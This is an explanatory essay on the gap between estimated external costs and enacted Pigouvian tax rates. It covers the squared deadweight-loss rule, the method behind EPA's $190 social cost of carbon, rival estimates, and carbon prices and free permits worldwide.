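# The gap between estimated external costs and enacted Pigouvian tax rates

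## What a Pigouvian tax is and how a shortfall is measured

A Pigouvian tax is a tax on an activity that harms people who are neither its buyers nor its sellers. Economists call such harm an external cost. For example, smoke from a brick kiln harms neighbours who neither sell nor buy the bricks. Ideally, the tax rate equals the marginal external cost, which is the external cost of one more unit, such as a ton of carbon dioxide or a gallon of petrol.

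Governments tax carbon, motor fuel, alcohol and tobacco, and economists have tried to price the harm from all four. The tax rates are often far below these estimates, and in a few places above them. The causes of these gaps matter beyond the four existing taxes, because the reasoning behind these taxes would also put a price on any activity that risks enormous harm to outsiders, including building advanced AI.

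The tax is named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou (1877–1959). In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), he collected cases in which a service that one person pays for harms someone else, who is not compensated. Factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and adds to the neighbours' washing bills. Motor cars wear out the roads. Drinking creates a need for more policemen and prisons, which the public pays for. A landlord and a tenant can change a lease that leads to waste, but people who breathe smoke have no contract with the factory. Pigou wrote that the State can step in, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". He thought the British petrol duty of his day applied the principle only "in a very incomplete and partial manner".

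### A market with one harmful product

Suppose brickmakers can produce any quantity at a cost of $40 a ton. Nobody buys bricks at $100 a ton, and each $1 cut in the price raises purchases by 1,000 tons a year. Smoke from the kilns does $20 of damage per ton of bricks, regardless of output. Competition keeps the price at $40, so buyers purchase 60,000 tons a year.

Some of those bricks are not worth making. The buyer of the 50,000th ton values it at $50, but it costs $40 to make and does $20 of damage, so society spends $60 to get $50. The 30,000th ton is worth making because its buyer values it at $70. The value to the buyer falls to exactly $60 at the 40,000th ton. A tax of $20 a ton raises the price to $60, so buyers stop at 40,000 tons. The government does not have to know which buyers want bricks most. Smoke from the remaining production still does $800,000 of damage a year, but the bricks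 are worth at least their production cost plus that damage.

In CORE Econ's textbook, *Solving the problem* gives the general proof. Producers who pay a tax increase output until their private marginal cost plus the tax equals the price. The best output is the one at which private marginal cost plus marginal external cost equals the price. Both conditions hold at the same output when the tax equals the marginal external cost at that output.

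In the brick market, the tax costs buyers $1 million a year, but it raises $800,000 for the treasury and reduces the damage to neighbours by $400,000, a net gain of $200,000. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify* (2025), a paper on carbon taxation, adds the standard condition that the tax would be optimal if the government could compensate winners and losers through lump sums that distort nothing. Without compensation, the losers have good reason to lobby and vote against the tax.

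### Enacted rate, effective rate, enacted share

The enacted rate is the rate in the statute or, where a legislature caps emissions and lets firms trade permits, the market price of a permit. The enacted share is this rate divided by the estimated marginal external cost. A share of 1 means there is no gap, and a share above 1 means the rate exceeds the estimate.

The effective rate is the average payment per unit of harm after exemptions, free permits and subsidies, and it can be much lower than the enacted rate. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and each ton does $100 of harm. Its legislature caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry, which produce 25 million of those tons, and permits trade at $80. The government gives away half the permits, so firms pay $80 on only 12.5 million tons, or $1 billion in total. Spread over all 100 million tons,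 that is an effective rate of $10 a ton. The country therefore charges a tenth of the harm, even though the enacted share is 0.8.

Exemptions and free permits both lower the average rate paid, but exemptions weaken the incentive to cut emissions more. An exempt firm saves no tax by emitting less. A firm with a free permit can sell it for $80 if it doesn't use it, so the firm keeps much of the incentive even though it paid nothing for the permit.

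### What a shortfall costs

Let *h* be the marginal external cost, *t* the tax, and *b* the number of units by which purchases fall when the price rises by a dollar. A tax below *h* leaves the price too low by *h* − *t*, so people buy *b*(*h* − *t*) units too many. The last extra unit costs society *h* − *t* more than it is worth, and this excess shrinks steadily to zero as purchases fall to the best quantity. The total loss is therefore the area of a triangle with base *b*(*h* − *t*) and height *h* − *t*, which is ½*b*(*h* − *t*)².

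Now write the tax as a share *r* of the harm, so that *t* = *rh*. The loss becomes ½*bh*²(1 − *r*)². With no tax it is ½*bh*². The fraction of the original loss that remains is therefore (1 − *r*)². In the brick market:

| Tax per ton | Enacted share | Tons sold | Yearly loss | Share of original loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 60,000 | $200,000 | 100% |
| $2 | 0.1 | 58,000 | $162,000 | 81% |
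| $10 | 0.5 | 50,000 | $50,000 | 25% |
| $20 | 1 | 40,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $30 | 1.5 | 30,000 | $50,000 | 25% |
| $40 | 2 | 20,000 | $200,000 | 100% |

The first dollars of tax do the most good because they stop the purchases whose value to the buyer falls furthest below their full cost. Raising the tax from zero to a tenth of the harm removes 19% of the loss, while the last tenth removes 1%. A tax at half the harm removes three quarters of the loss. A tax set too high causes the same loss as one set too low by the same amount, so a tax at double the harm is as bad as no tax.

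These percentages don't measure the absolute size of the loss, and 25% of a very large loss may still be very large. Without a tax, the loss grows with the square of the harm per unit, so a product that does twice the harm causes four times the loss.

The rule also depends on everyone facing the same rate. In the permit example, 4% of the loss remains for the covered quarter of emissions and all of it remains for the exempt three quarters, so about 76% remains overall if both groups respond to prices alike. The formula gives 4% with the enacted share of 0.8 and 81% with the effective share of 0.1, which is much closer. The headline rate is therefore a poor guide to what a tax achieves when coverage is narrow.

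The formula breaks down when the damage is very high. If smoke did more than $60 of damage a ton, no brick would be worth making, and a tax equal to the harm would close the kilns. CORE Econ gives the real example of chlordecone, a pesticide used on banana plantations in Guadeloupe and Martinique. It did so much damage that any banana grown with it cost society more than its market price. A tax equal to the damage would have worked as a ban. The law did not ban chlordecone until 1993, 14 years after it first appeared on a list of carcinogens.

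### When harm rises with quantity

Each extra unit often does more damage than the one before, so assuming constant harm per unit is a simplification. When harm rises this way, the tax should match the harm from an extra unit at the best quantity, which may be far below the harm from an extra unit at today's quantity.

CORE Econ's main example is an imaginary pesticide that runs off banana plantations into fishing waters. Without a tax, the plantations grow 80,000 tons, and the last ton does $275 of damage. At the best output of 38,000 tons, the last ton does $105 of damage, so the right tax is $105 a ton. An analyst who compared that tax with the $275 of damage in the untaxed market would report an enacted share of 0.38, even though there was no gap.

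The squared rule can still hold here if the analyst divides the actual tax by the correct tax. In a CORE Econ exercise about a noisy robot factory next to a nurses' dormitory, costs rise in straight lines, robots sell for $340, and the best policy is an $80 tax that cuts output from 120 to 80. The last robot produced causes $120 of harm without the tax and $80 with it. A $40 tax is half the correct rate and leaves 25% of the loss, as the rule predicts. If the analyst divided the $40 by the untaxed harm of $120 instead, the tax would appear to be a third of the correct rate, and the rule would wrongly put the remaining loss at 44%. When the lines are curved, as in the banana case, the rule is only approximate.

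The issue is minor for carbon within one country, because a country's yearly emissions are too small to change the damage from the next ton by much. It matters more for traffic congestion, because the harm from one more car depends on how full the road already is.

### Pigou's doubt about governments

This arithmetic gives a legislature no reason to follow it, as Pigou recognized. In a later chapter of *The Economics of Welfare*, he grants that a divergence between private and social returns makes a prima facie case for intervention, but warns against comparing real markets with the best adjustment that economists can imagine in their studies. Public authorities, he writes, are liable "to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption". He was writing about public control and operation of industry in general, not only tax rates. But he thought that expert commissions, whose members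 served long terms out of reach of electoral pressure, had made useful intervention more likely than before.

In *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, Medema (2006) found the same caution in a 1935 essay, where Pigou held that a government's fitness to act varies with the place, the time and the kind of failure. Pigou was blunter in *Some Aspects of the Welfare State* (1954), writing that we seldom know enough to decide where and how far the State should interfere when private and public costs differ. Because "politicians are not philosopher kings", he added, even a perfect blueprint might soon give way to the propaganda of pressure groups.

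Pigou never offered the textbook rule as a standing instruction to governments, as the historians Aslanbeigui and Oakes argue in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*. They call it "a mistake to suppose that he advocated taxes on externalities", because he judged policies case by case and hedged every verdict. That seems a little strong, since Pigou called the principle "susceptible of general application".

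His two worries also predict different errors. Ignorance could push a rate in either direction. Pressure from organised taxpayers pushes it down.

### One rate for people who do different harm

Even if a government knows the average harm exactly, a uniform tax is easy to design only if each person's extra unit does the same damage, as the law professor Victor Fleischer pointed out in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* (2015). Carbon taxes meet this condition because a ton does the same harm whoever emits it, but many food and sin taxes do not. Fleischer concluded that Pigouvian taxes are likely to be the best instrument when the harm resembles global pollution or when officials can easily observe and sort the differences in harm, as with congestion charges.

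Any single tax rate on alcohol is too high for a person having one beer and too low for a person having their tenth. *Designing alcohol taxes* (O'Connell, Griffith and Smith, 2017) cites US figures showing that frequent binge drinkers are 7% of the population but account for around 75% of the costs of excessive drinking.

The usual reply is that a single rate can still do good if it is the right average. Diamond (1973) showed in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* that when demand depends only on price, the best uniform charge is an average of the harms people cause, weighted by how much each person's purchases respond to price. This can differ a good deal from average harm per drink. Suppose light-drinking households buy 7 drinks a week and do no harm, heavy-drinking households buy 35 and do $1 of harm per drink, and there are five light households for every heavy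 one. Each group buys half the drinks, so the average harm is 50 cents. O'Connell and colleagues found that a 1% price rise cuts purchases by more than 2% in the lightest-drinking households and by only 0.7% in the heaviest. With responses of 2% and 0.7%, only about a quarter of the drinks a tax prevents would have been harmful, so the best single rate is about 26 cents. A tax at that rate would have an enacted share of about 0.5, but raising it would make matters worse.

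Governments can do better by varying the rate across products, if heavy and light drinkers buy different things. O'Connell and colleagues estimated that setting optimal rates on 18 types of alcohol, which would raise taxes on strong spirits and bring the tax on cider into line with beer, would be worth more than £1 billion a year compared with the UK system of the time. That figure includes the benefit of correcting the general level of tax as well as varying it. CORE Econ similarly points out that a tax on a pesticide gives banana growers a reason to switch chemicals, while a tax on bananas does not. Fleischer's objection is therefore a good reason to choose the taxed item carefully and to distrust simple averages, but it does not mean the right rate is zero, and it barely applies to carbon.

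### Three questions about a measured gap

Estimates of external cost are uncertain. The US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $190 for a ton of carbon dioxide, for example, depends heavily on how much weight damage in the distant future gets today. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm before measuring it. Pigou's own list included the disappointment of a motorist whose car is no longer the latest model. Timothy Taylor (2017), on the blog Conversable Economist, observed that almost any policy argument can be framed as a claim about external harm, which leaves open how to limit the choice of cases.

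An enacted tax rate can be fairly compared with an estimate of external cost only if both refer to the same unit of harm, at the right quantity, with the right average. The comparison also has to account for other policies. Nye (2008), in *The Pigou Problem*, imagined an island where each mile of driving does $1 of harm and people drive 20% too much. If the victims pay drivers to stay at home, or the authorities restrict parking, driving may fall to the best level without a tax. Each mile still does $1 of harm, so a researcher who measured only the harm would recommend a $1 tax that made everyone worse off on balance. Nye's example does not establish that real regulations close real gaps, but it does mean that an enacted share below 1 could overstate the shortfall when other policies already reduce driving. A subsidy to drivers would make it understate the shortfall.

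The legislature may have chosen that rate because it doubted the estimate, worried about poor households, or gave in to the industry that would pay. It may also not have considered harm at all. In 1920 Pigou attributed special taxes on drink to the damage that drink does, but in 1954 he wrote that the State really taxes alcohol and tobacco because it can easily raise a large revenue from them. A tax set to raise revenue can be close to the estimated harm by accident, so even an enacted share of 1 is weak evidence that the legislature meant to charge for the damage.

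## How the $190 social cost of carbon was calculated

The social cost of carbon is the marginal external cost of carbon dioxide, or the present value of all future damage from emitting one more metric ton. In November 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated it at $190 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes the method, which counts damage worldwide.

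The harm from a single ton of carbon dioxide can't be measured directly, so EPA's analysts estimated it by running a model twice. The first run was a baseline. The second was identical except for an added pulse of carbon dioxide in one year, which made the modeled world slightly warmer and slightly increased damage in the years up to 2300. The analysts discounted each year's extra damage to the year of the pulse, added up the results, and divided by the tons in the pulse to get the cost per ton. They repeated this 10,000 times, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time, and took the mean.

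### People, incomes and temperature

EPA started with projections of population, income and emissions from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. More people and higher incomes mean more emissions, and richer people will pay more to avoid a given harm.

Researchers projected population by extending the United Nations' statistical method to 2300 and revised it after ten demographers reviewed the results. Their average projection has world population peaking at 11.2 billion and falling below 10 billion by 2300. They projected income by combining a statistical model of 113 countries over 118 years with the judgments of ten economists. In these projections, average income grows by about 1.6% a year for most of this century and by 1.1% a year after 2200.

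Another ten experts projected emissions, allowing for the climate policies they expected governments to adopt. In the mean projection, global carbon dioxide emissions peak before 2030 at 42 billion tons a year. Four of the five scenarios behind earlier federal estimates had assumed no substantial new climate policy. Allowing for new policies probably lowered the estimate, because an extra ton does less harm in a cooler world.

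A climate model called FaIR then converts emissions into temperatures. It is simple enough to run thousands of times and reproduces the temperature results of much larger models. In its median version, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by about 3°C, with a 90% range of roughly 2°C to 5°C. A pulse of carbon dioxide raises the temperature within a few years, and the extra warmth persists for centuries. The models behind the earlier federal estimates responded more slowly at first, which matters because discounting reduces early damage least.

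Projections of sea level rise are less certain. EPA used two models, whose average projections for 2300 are 2 metres and 4 metres of rise. The higher projection includes a rapid collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs, and EPA kept both models because nobody had established how likely that collapse is.

### Three ways to price the damage

A damage function turns a temperature into a sum of money. EPA used three and averaged the results.

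The first comes from the Climate Impact Lab, a consortium of climate scientists and economists, and divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions. To estimate deaths, the lab's researchers compared hot and ordinary years in the same places, using records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's people. They also compared hot places with cool ones, and rich places with poor ones, to see how far people adapt. They used these results to estimate deaths in regions without records. Similar methods cover energy use, working hours and six staple crops. A separate model covers coasts and calculates the cheapest mix of sea walls and retreat for each stretch of shoreline.

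Resources for the Future built the second model, GIVE. It covers 184 countries and draws mainly on pooled results from published studies. It puts a dollar value on deaths from heat and cold, energy for heating and cooling buildings, effects on four crops, and coastal damage, but not on lost work.

The third is a 2017 meta-analysis in which Howard and Sterner fitted a curve to 20 published studies of total damage at different temperatures. EPA chose the version of the curve that gives the lowest social cost of carbon. It left out their terms for catastrophe and for slower economic growth, whose size varied widely between versions. It also did not add the 25% that some modellers include for omitted damage.

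At a 2% discount rate, the three damage functions give $190, $190 and $200. This agreement is a little less reassuring than it looks, because all three runs use the same population, climate and discounting assumptions, and the first two use the same model of coastal costs. The estimates also differ more for later emissions. For a ton emitted in 2080, the Climate Impact Lab's function gives $450 and GIVE gives $360.

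Deaths make up the largest share of the damage in both detailed models, while the meta-analysis has no breakdown. The share is larger in the Climate Impact Lab's model, even though it allows for people adapting to heat as they grow richer. Much of the $190 therefore depends on the dollar value assigned to each death.

EPA valued deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of dying, expressed per death avoided. For Americans in 2020 this was $10.05 million. For other countries EPA scaled it in proportion to average income, so a death in a country with a tenth of US income counts as about $1 million. This assumes that people everywhere would give up a similar fraction of their income for a little more safety. Such scaling is common in the literature, but someone who gives a death in Niger the same weight as a death in Ohio would get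 a much higher social cost of carbon from the same science.

### Discounting

Small changes in the discount rate change the estimated social cost of carbon a great deal. A hundred dollars of damage a century from now counts as $8.50 today at a rate of 2.5% a year, $13.80 at 2% and $22.60 at 1.5%.

EPA's rates vary with economic growth, following a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

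*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. *ρ* measures pure impatience, the preference for welfare now over welfare later. *η* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In the 2% case, EPA set *ρ* at 0.2% and *η* at 1.24. If consumption grows by 1.4% a year, the discount rate is about 1.9%. If it grows by only 0.5%, people in the future are poorer, the rate is about 0.8%, and damage to them counts for more.

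Uncertainty about growth also lowers the effective rate over long periods. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A dollar of damage in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and 5 cents at 3%. The average is 21 cents, which is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.6%. So the 2% rate applies only to the first decade or so, and the effective rate declines after that.

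EPA based its starting discount rates mainly on what savers earn. After inflation, ten-year US government bonds returned between 1.55% and 1.98% a year from 1991 to 2020, depending on how one measures expected inflation. If the period starts in 1973, the range is 2.1% to 2.8%. Three surveys of economists also found a median preferred rate of 2%.

Some economists object that market returns are the wrong guide to what one generation owes another. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later welfare less weight just because it comes later. The objection is weaker here than it would be against a higher *ρ*, because EPA's 0.2% is already close to zero and most of the discounting comes from the assumption that future people will be richer.

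The estimates were $120 a ton at a 2.5% discount rate, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. A half-point change in the rate affects the estimate far more than the choice among the three damage functions, which moves the central figure by about $10.

### What the $190 leaves out

EPA listed many kinds of damage that it could not price, and the estimate counts them as zero. They include most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, tipping points in natural or social systems, ocean acidification, conflict, migration, the loss of species and most non-fatal illness. The model does include two of the best-known benefits of emissions, which are that carbon dioxide helps crops grow and that warmer winters kill fewer people. EPA concluded that the estimate is probably too low.

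Fisher-Vanden, one of the peer reviewers, was less sure than EPA that the $190 figure is too low. In the exchange that EPA published, Fisher-Vanden commented that the factors left out could move the estimate in either direction, and that it is hard to tell whether the estimated damage in the far future is too high or too low because it depends on how well a richer world adapts. EPA replied by restating that the figure is likely an underestimate.

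EPA seems to have the better case on the omitted categories, since most of them are harms. Fisher-Vanden's point applies more to the damage already in the model. GIVE, for example, assumes that people centuries from now will respond to heat as they do today, so its damage estimate could be too high if cooling improves.

### The same figure in 2026

The $190 figure is out of date for two reasons. First, a ton emitted later does more harm because the climate is under more stress and the population is richer. EPA's estimate rises from $190 for 2020 to $230 for 2030, and linear interpolation gives about $214 for 2026. Second, US prices have risen by a little over a quarter since 2020, and adjusting for this raises the $214 to roughly $270.

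| Starting discount rate | 2020 emissions, 2020 dollars | 2026 emissions, 2020 dollars | 2026 emissions, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $132 | about $170 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $214 | about $270 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $364 | about $460 |

Comparing a current carbon price with the old $190 figure understates the gap. An $80 permit price in 2026 gives an enacted share of 0.42 against $190, but only 0.30 against $270. By the squared rule, about half of the original loss remains at that price, while using $190 would put it at about a third.

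### Why other estimates run from $35 to more than $1,200

Before 2023, EPA used a central value of $51, which a federal working group had derived from three older models at a constant discount rate of 3%. Most of the increase to $190 probably came from lower discount rates. EPA's new method gives a value 58% higher at 2% than at 2.5%, and 79% higher at 1.5% than at 2%. If that pattern continues at higher rates, the new method would give about $80 at 3%. By this rough estimate, better models multiplied the old figure by about 1.6, and lower discount rates multiplied the result by about 2.4.

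Published estimates are typically lower than EPA's. In *Conceptual winsorizing*, Tol (2025) used a database of 14,152 estimates from 446 papers published between 1980 and 2024. The median is $128 per ton of carbon, or about $35 per ton of carbon dioxide, since burning a ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. The $35 is for 2019 emissions in 2015 dollars. With Tol's growth rate of 2% a year and inflation of more than a third since 2015, it becomes roughly $55 in 2026, about a fifth of EPA's figure for the same year and in the same dollars.

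The mean of the same estimates is $2,434 per ton of carbon, or about $660 per ton of carbon dioxide. This mean is almost useless because a few estimates run as high as $200 million and the standard error is more than three times the mean. Tol proposes capping each estimate at what people could afford to pay. *Meta-emulation* (Tol 2025) gives implausible estimates less weight and reports a mean of around $400 per ton of carbon, or $109 per ton of carbon dioxide, for 2025 emissions in 2024 dollars.

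A tax should match the mean of the possible damages rather than the median, because a small chance of very large damage is part of the expected cost. Kling, another of EPA's reviewers, made a similar point about benefit-cost analysis. The median of published estimates also differs from the median of the possible damages, because published estimates depend on which papers economists chose to write and which assumptions they copied from each other.

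Tol found that these papers assume more impatience than experts recommend. Substituting experts' views from two surveys raises the median by $21 or $56 per ton of carbon ($6 or $15 per ton of carbon dioxide), depending on the survey. But replacing the literature's assumptions about attitudes to consumption over time with measured attitudes lowers the median by $52 per ton of carbon. High estimates are more sensitive to impatience than low ones. Raising it by one percentage point lowers the median by $66 per ton of carbon and the 95th percentile by $329.

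In *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), Moore, Drupp and colleagues estimated about $283 per ton of carbon dioxide, well above EPA's $190. They pooled 1,823 estimates from 147 papers and used a machine-learning method to predict what the literature would show under assumptions they considered sound. Tol objects that they dropped many papers as too old or too new, and that their method extrapolates poorly beyond the data. The EPA and Moore estimates draw on overlapping research, and much of the difference between them comes from who chose the assumptions.

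Adding new categories of damage can also change the figure. In January 2026, Bernie Bastien-Olvera and colleagues published an estimate that counts harm to fisheries, corals, mangroves and seaports. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that including these harms raised their figure from $51 (coincidentally the same as the old federal value) to $97. The extra $46 can't simply be added to EPA's $190, because the two models also differ in ways unrelated to the ocean. Some of the new harm is also hard to price. The team had to make simple assumptions about how easily money can make up for losing the enjoyment of a reef.

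*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) gives the highest prominent estimate, using a different kind of evidence: how world output changed after years when the whole planet was unusually warm. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a global temperature shock scaled to 1°C cut world GDP per person by 14% after six years. Such shocks partly fade, so Bilal and Känzig also calculated the effect of a permanent 1°C rise, which would cut GDP per person by 22%. They put this effect into a model of economic growth and, in their January 2026 revision, obtained a social cost of carbon above $1,200, with a 95% confidence interval from $399 to $2,015.

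When Bilal and Känzig used each country's own temperature instead of global temperature, as earlier researchers had, the same model gave $149, which was not statistically significant. They say this is because comparing countries cancels out whatever affects all of them in the same year. Warm oceans bring droughts, storms and extreme rain to many places at once, and they attribute about half of the effect to this kind of extreme weather.

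In *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, Trembath and Brown criticized the first version, which gave $1,056. They argued that yearly fluctuations in global temperature are only about 0.1°C, so the method extrapolates from small, brief changes to large, permanent ones. They also suspected that the result depended on one unusual way of removing the long-term trend.

The second complaint is now weaker, because Bilal and Känzig report much the same result with several other methods, including simple year-to-year differences, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has published the paper. The first complaint still stands. They acknowledge the assumption but reply that conventional estimates share it. Their results have also changed between drafts. In the November 2024 version, 1°C of warming cut world output by 12% and the social cost was $1,367. In the latest, the cut is over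 20% and the social cost is somewhat lower. The estimate deserves some weight as a warning that EPA's figure could be far too low, but its parts have changed too much between drafts for it to be a sound basis for a tax rate.

The choice of estimate can determine whether a carbon price is above or below the estimated external cost. A price of $80 is almost 50% higher than the 2026 equivalent of Tol's median, but it is 30% of EPA's estimate and less than 7% of Bilal and Känzig's. EPA's estimate is imprecise, but it is the most useful single benchmark because its steps are public, outside reviewers examined them, and its central discount rate is close to both market returns and expert opinion.

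### Whether any central number is defensible

Some critics reject this kind of estimate altogether. Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that historical data cannot show how climate affects national economies. The effect differs between regions and changes as people grow rich enough to adapt. There is too little data to estimate all that variation, so researchers must assume that some of it doesn't exist. A few economic disasters and miracles can then change the result, and climate has a small influence on GDP compared with everything else that affects it. When Curtin and Burgess re-ran prominent studies, modest changes in method made economically important differences to the results. They call the problem "axiomatic and irreducible", meaning that more careful statistics would not remove it.

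Curtin lists Bilal and Känzig's paper among the studies that use this approach. Pielke (2026) goes further in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics* and argues that the question was never answerable.

The criticism applies less to EPA's figure, because two of its three damage functions add up separate estimates for deaths, crops, energy and coasts instead of inferring damage from national GDP. Researchers can observe that more people die in a heatwave without knowing how warming affects economic growth. Some of the same doubt still applies, because these two functions also extrapolate from recent weather to a distant and much hotter future, and the Climate Impact Lab has to infer adaptation by comparing places that differ in many ways besides temperature.

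Even if the critics are entirely right, a tax of zero would not be justified. A legislature that declines to tax carbon because the harm is uncertain has still chosen a rate of zero, which is right only if the expected harm is zero. Curtin and Burgess say they do not dismiss the external cost of carbon. Jabusch made the same distinction between limited data and limited damage in response to readers who took their paper as evidence that climate barely affects growth. But if the critics are right, no one can be confident that the right tax is $190 rather than, say, $100 or $400.

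A US federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2008. The Department of Transportation had set a fuel economy standard without putting any value on lower emissions. The judges sent the rule back, writing that there was a range of possible values but that the value was "certainly not zero". EPA says it began regularly including the social cost of carbon in its analyses after that ruling.

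In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the federal working group and withdrew its estimates. On 5 May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). He told them to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then as little as the statute allows. He also told agencies that must count tons of emissions not to convert them into dollars, and expected the cases that need a dollar figure to be "few to none".

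Clark's stated reason is that climate damage is so uncertain that a dollar figure would mislead the public when set beside more concrete costs. The memorandum's list of unknowns includes future population, economic growth, technology, discount rates and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. EPA's method already treats population and growth as uncertain and reports results at three discount rates. Uncertainty of this kind also tends to raise the average damage estimate, because very bad outcomes lie further from the middle than very good ones. Leaving out the dollar figure has the same effect on the benefit-cost calculation as setting it to zero. An agency could in principle still give emissions serious weight in words, but the order to consider them as little as possible mostly rules that out.

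In February 2026 EPA went further and repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which had been the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. The US federal government now has no official price for a ton of carbon dioxide. Canada's government, however, recommended in April 2023 that its departments use figures identical to EPA's.

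## What emitters pay for carbon

In April 2026 the world had 87 carbon taxes and permit markets. They covered just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a ton, and they raised $107 billion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026). A ton here means a ton of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas, such as methane, that would cause the same warming.

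The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* (2025) calculates the average by weighting each price by the tons of emissions it covers and excluding emissions with no price. The average can therefore fall when a big country starts charging a low price, even though more emitters pay than before. The Bank also publishes an average that counts unpriced emissions at zero. That average was about $5 in 2025, compared with $19 for covered emissions alone.

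EPA's estimate comes to about $270 for a ton emitted in 2026, in 2026 dollars. The average price on covered emissions is $21 a ton, so the enacted share is 0.08. Only 29% of emissions are covered, so the average price over all emissions is about $6 a ton and the enacted share is 0.02. Even with Tol's lower figure, a median of the published estimates of roughly $55 in the same dollars, the share is 0.38 on covered emissions and 0.11 over all emissions.

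Governments collect less than these prices suggest. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* puts the covered 29% of emissions at 15.6 billion tons, which implies a world total of about 54 billion tons. The $107 billion collected is therefore an effective worldwide rate of roughly $2 per ton, before counting fuel taxes and subsidies. That is less than 1% of EPA's estimate. Charging $21 on every covered ton would raise about three times as much revenue, and free permits explain most of the difference.

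### Prices from $2 to $170

| Carbon price | Price per ton, April 2026 | Enacted share | Share of the jurisdiction's emissions covered | Price spread over all its emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (tax) | $170 | 0.63 | 65% | $111 |
| Sweden (tax) | $155 | 0.57 | 40% | $62 |
| European Union (permits) | $85 | 0.31 | 36% | $31 |
| California (permits) | $29 | 0.11 | 76% | $22 |
| China (permits) | $12 | 0.04 | 52% | $6 |
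| Israel (tax, new in 2025) | $2 | 0.01 | 73% | about $1 |

The last column treats free permits as if firms had paid for them, so it overstates what emitters pay in the three permit markets.

Norway comes closest to the estimate, with a main rate of $170 a ton. A dataset by Geoffroy Dolphin and Magnus Merkle, which averages each country's prices over sectors and fuels, puts the price of Norway's covered emissions at $214 a ton in 2021 dollars. Adjusting for US inflation raises that to about $260, which would almost close the gap. Norway's offshore oil and gas producers pay the carbon tax and also need EU permits, which the World Bank lists separately, and this may explain part of the difference between $170 and $260. Exchange rates may explain some of the rest. Norwegians who pay for carbon probably pay between 60% of the estimate and nearly all of it.

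Uruguay's price is almost as high, at $166, but it applies to only 5% of the country's emissions. The government created it in 2022, largely by converting an existing duty on petrol. Sweden's tax falls mainly on motor and heating fuel, while its power stations and heavy industry buy EU permits. A Swedish steelworks therefore faces a little over half the price per ton that a Swedish driver does for the same harm.

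High prices like these apply to very few emissions. *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) uses the same dataset to sort the world's carbon dioxide emissions by price. Less than 0.5% are priced above $100 a ton, and about 5%, mostly in the EU system, are priced at $65 to $90. Most schemes charge under $10, and 71% of emissions have no price.

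By a rough estimate using the squared rule, a price of $85 removes about 53% of the loss on the emissions it covers, and a price of $10 removes about 7%. If all emissions respond to prices alike, about 95% of the original loss remains worldwide. More than half of the improvement comes from the 5% of emissions priced at European levels.

Burning a litre of petrol emits 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, according to Ritchie and Rosado. A carbon price of $21 adds 5 cents to a litre, which is less than petrol prices ordinarily move in a month. A carbon price equal to EPA's estimate would add 62 cents. A litre costs about $1.50 in a country like China and $0.82 in the United States.

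New systems tend to start with very low prices. India opened a permit market in 2026, but its permits have no price yet. The market covers 477 million tons, according to *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions and Hits Record $107 Billion*. That is nearly 1% of world emissions, about as much as the rise in coverage since 2025.

### Free permits

A firm that receives a fixed number of free permits still has much of the incentive to cut emissions. But in China and many other countries, the number of free permits rises with the firm's output, which weakens the incentive.

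Suppose the government gives a steelmaker free permits for 2 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, and the plant emits 2.2 tons. At the Chinese price of $12, the firm pays for 0.2 tons, or $2.40 per ton of steel, instead of the $26.40 it would pay without free permits. Its average payment is about $1.10 per ton of carbon dioxide. If it switches to a cleaner process, it still saves $12 for each ton of carbon dioxide it cuts. But if it makes one ton less steel, it saves only $2.40 in carbon costs, even though its emissions fall by 2.2 tons. The carbon price therefore adds little to the price of steel, and builders have little reason to use less of it.

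China's government currently gives away all the permits in its national market, basing the number on output. It sets separate benchmarks for coal and gas plants, so a power company gains little by switching from coal to gas. Systems that tie permits to output now cover 70% of the emissions under permit trading, according to the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025). In 2018, only two of twenty permit markets worked like this.

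The usual defence of output-based permits is that a firm facing the full carbon price might move production and its emissions to a country without one. These permits remove most of that risk and don't penalise economic growth. They may be the only kind of carbon price some governments will adopt. But they raise little or no revenue and barely change the price of the final product, so an enacted share of 0.04 overstates what China's system charges for harm.

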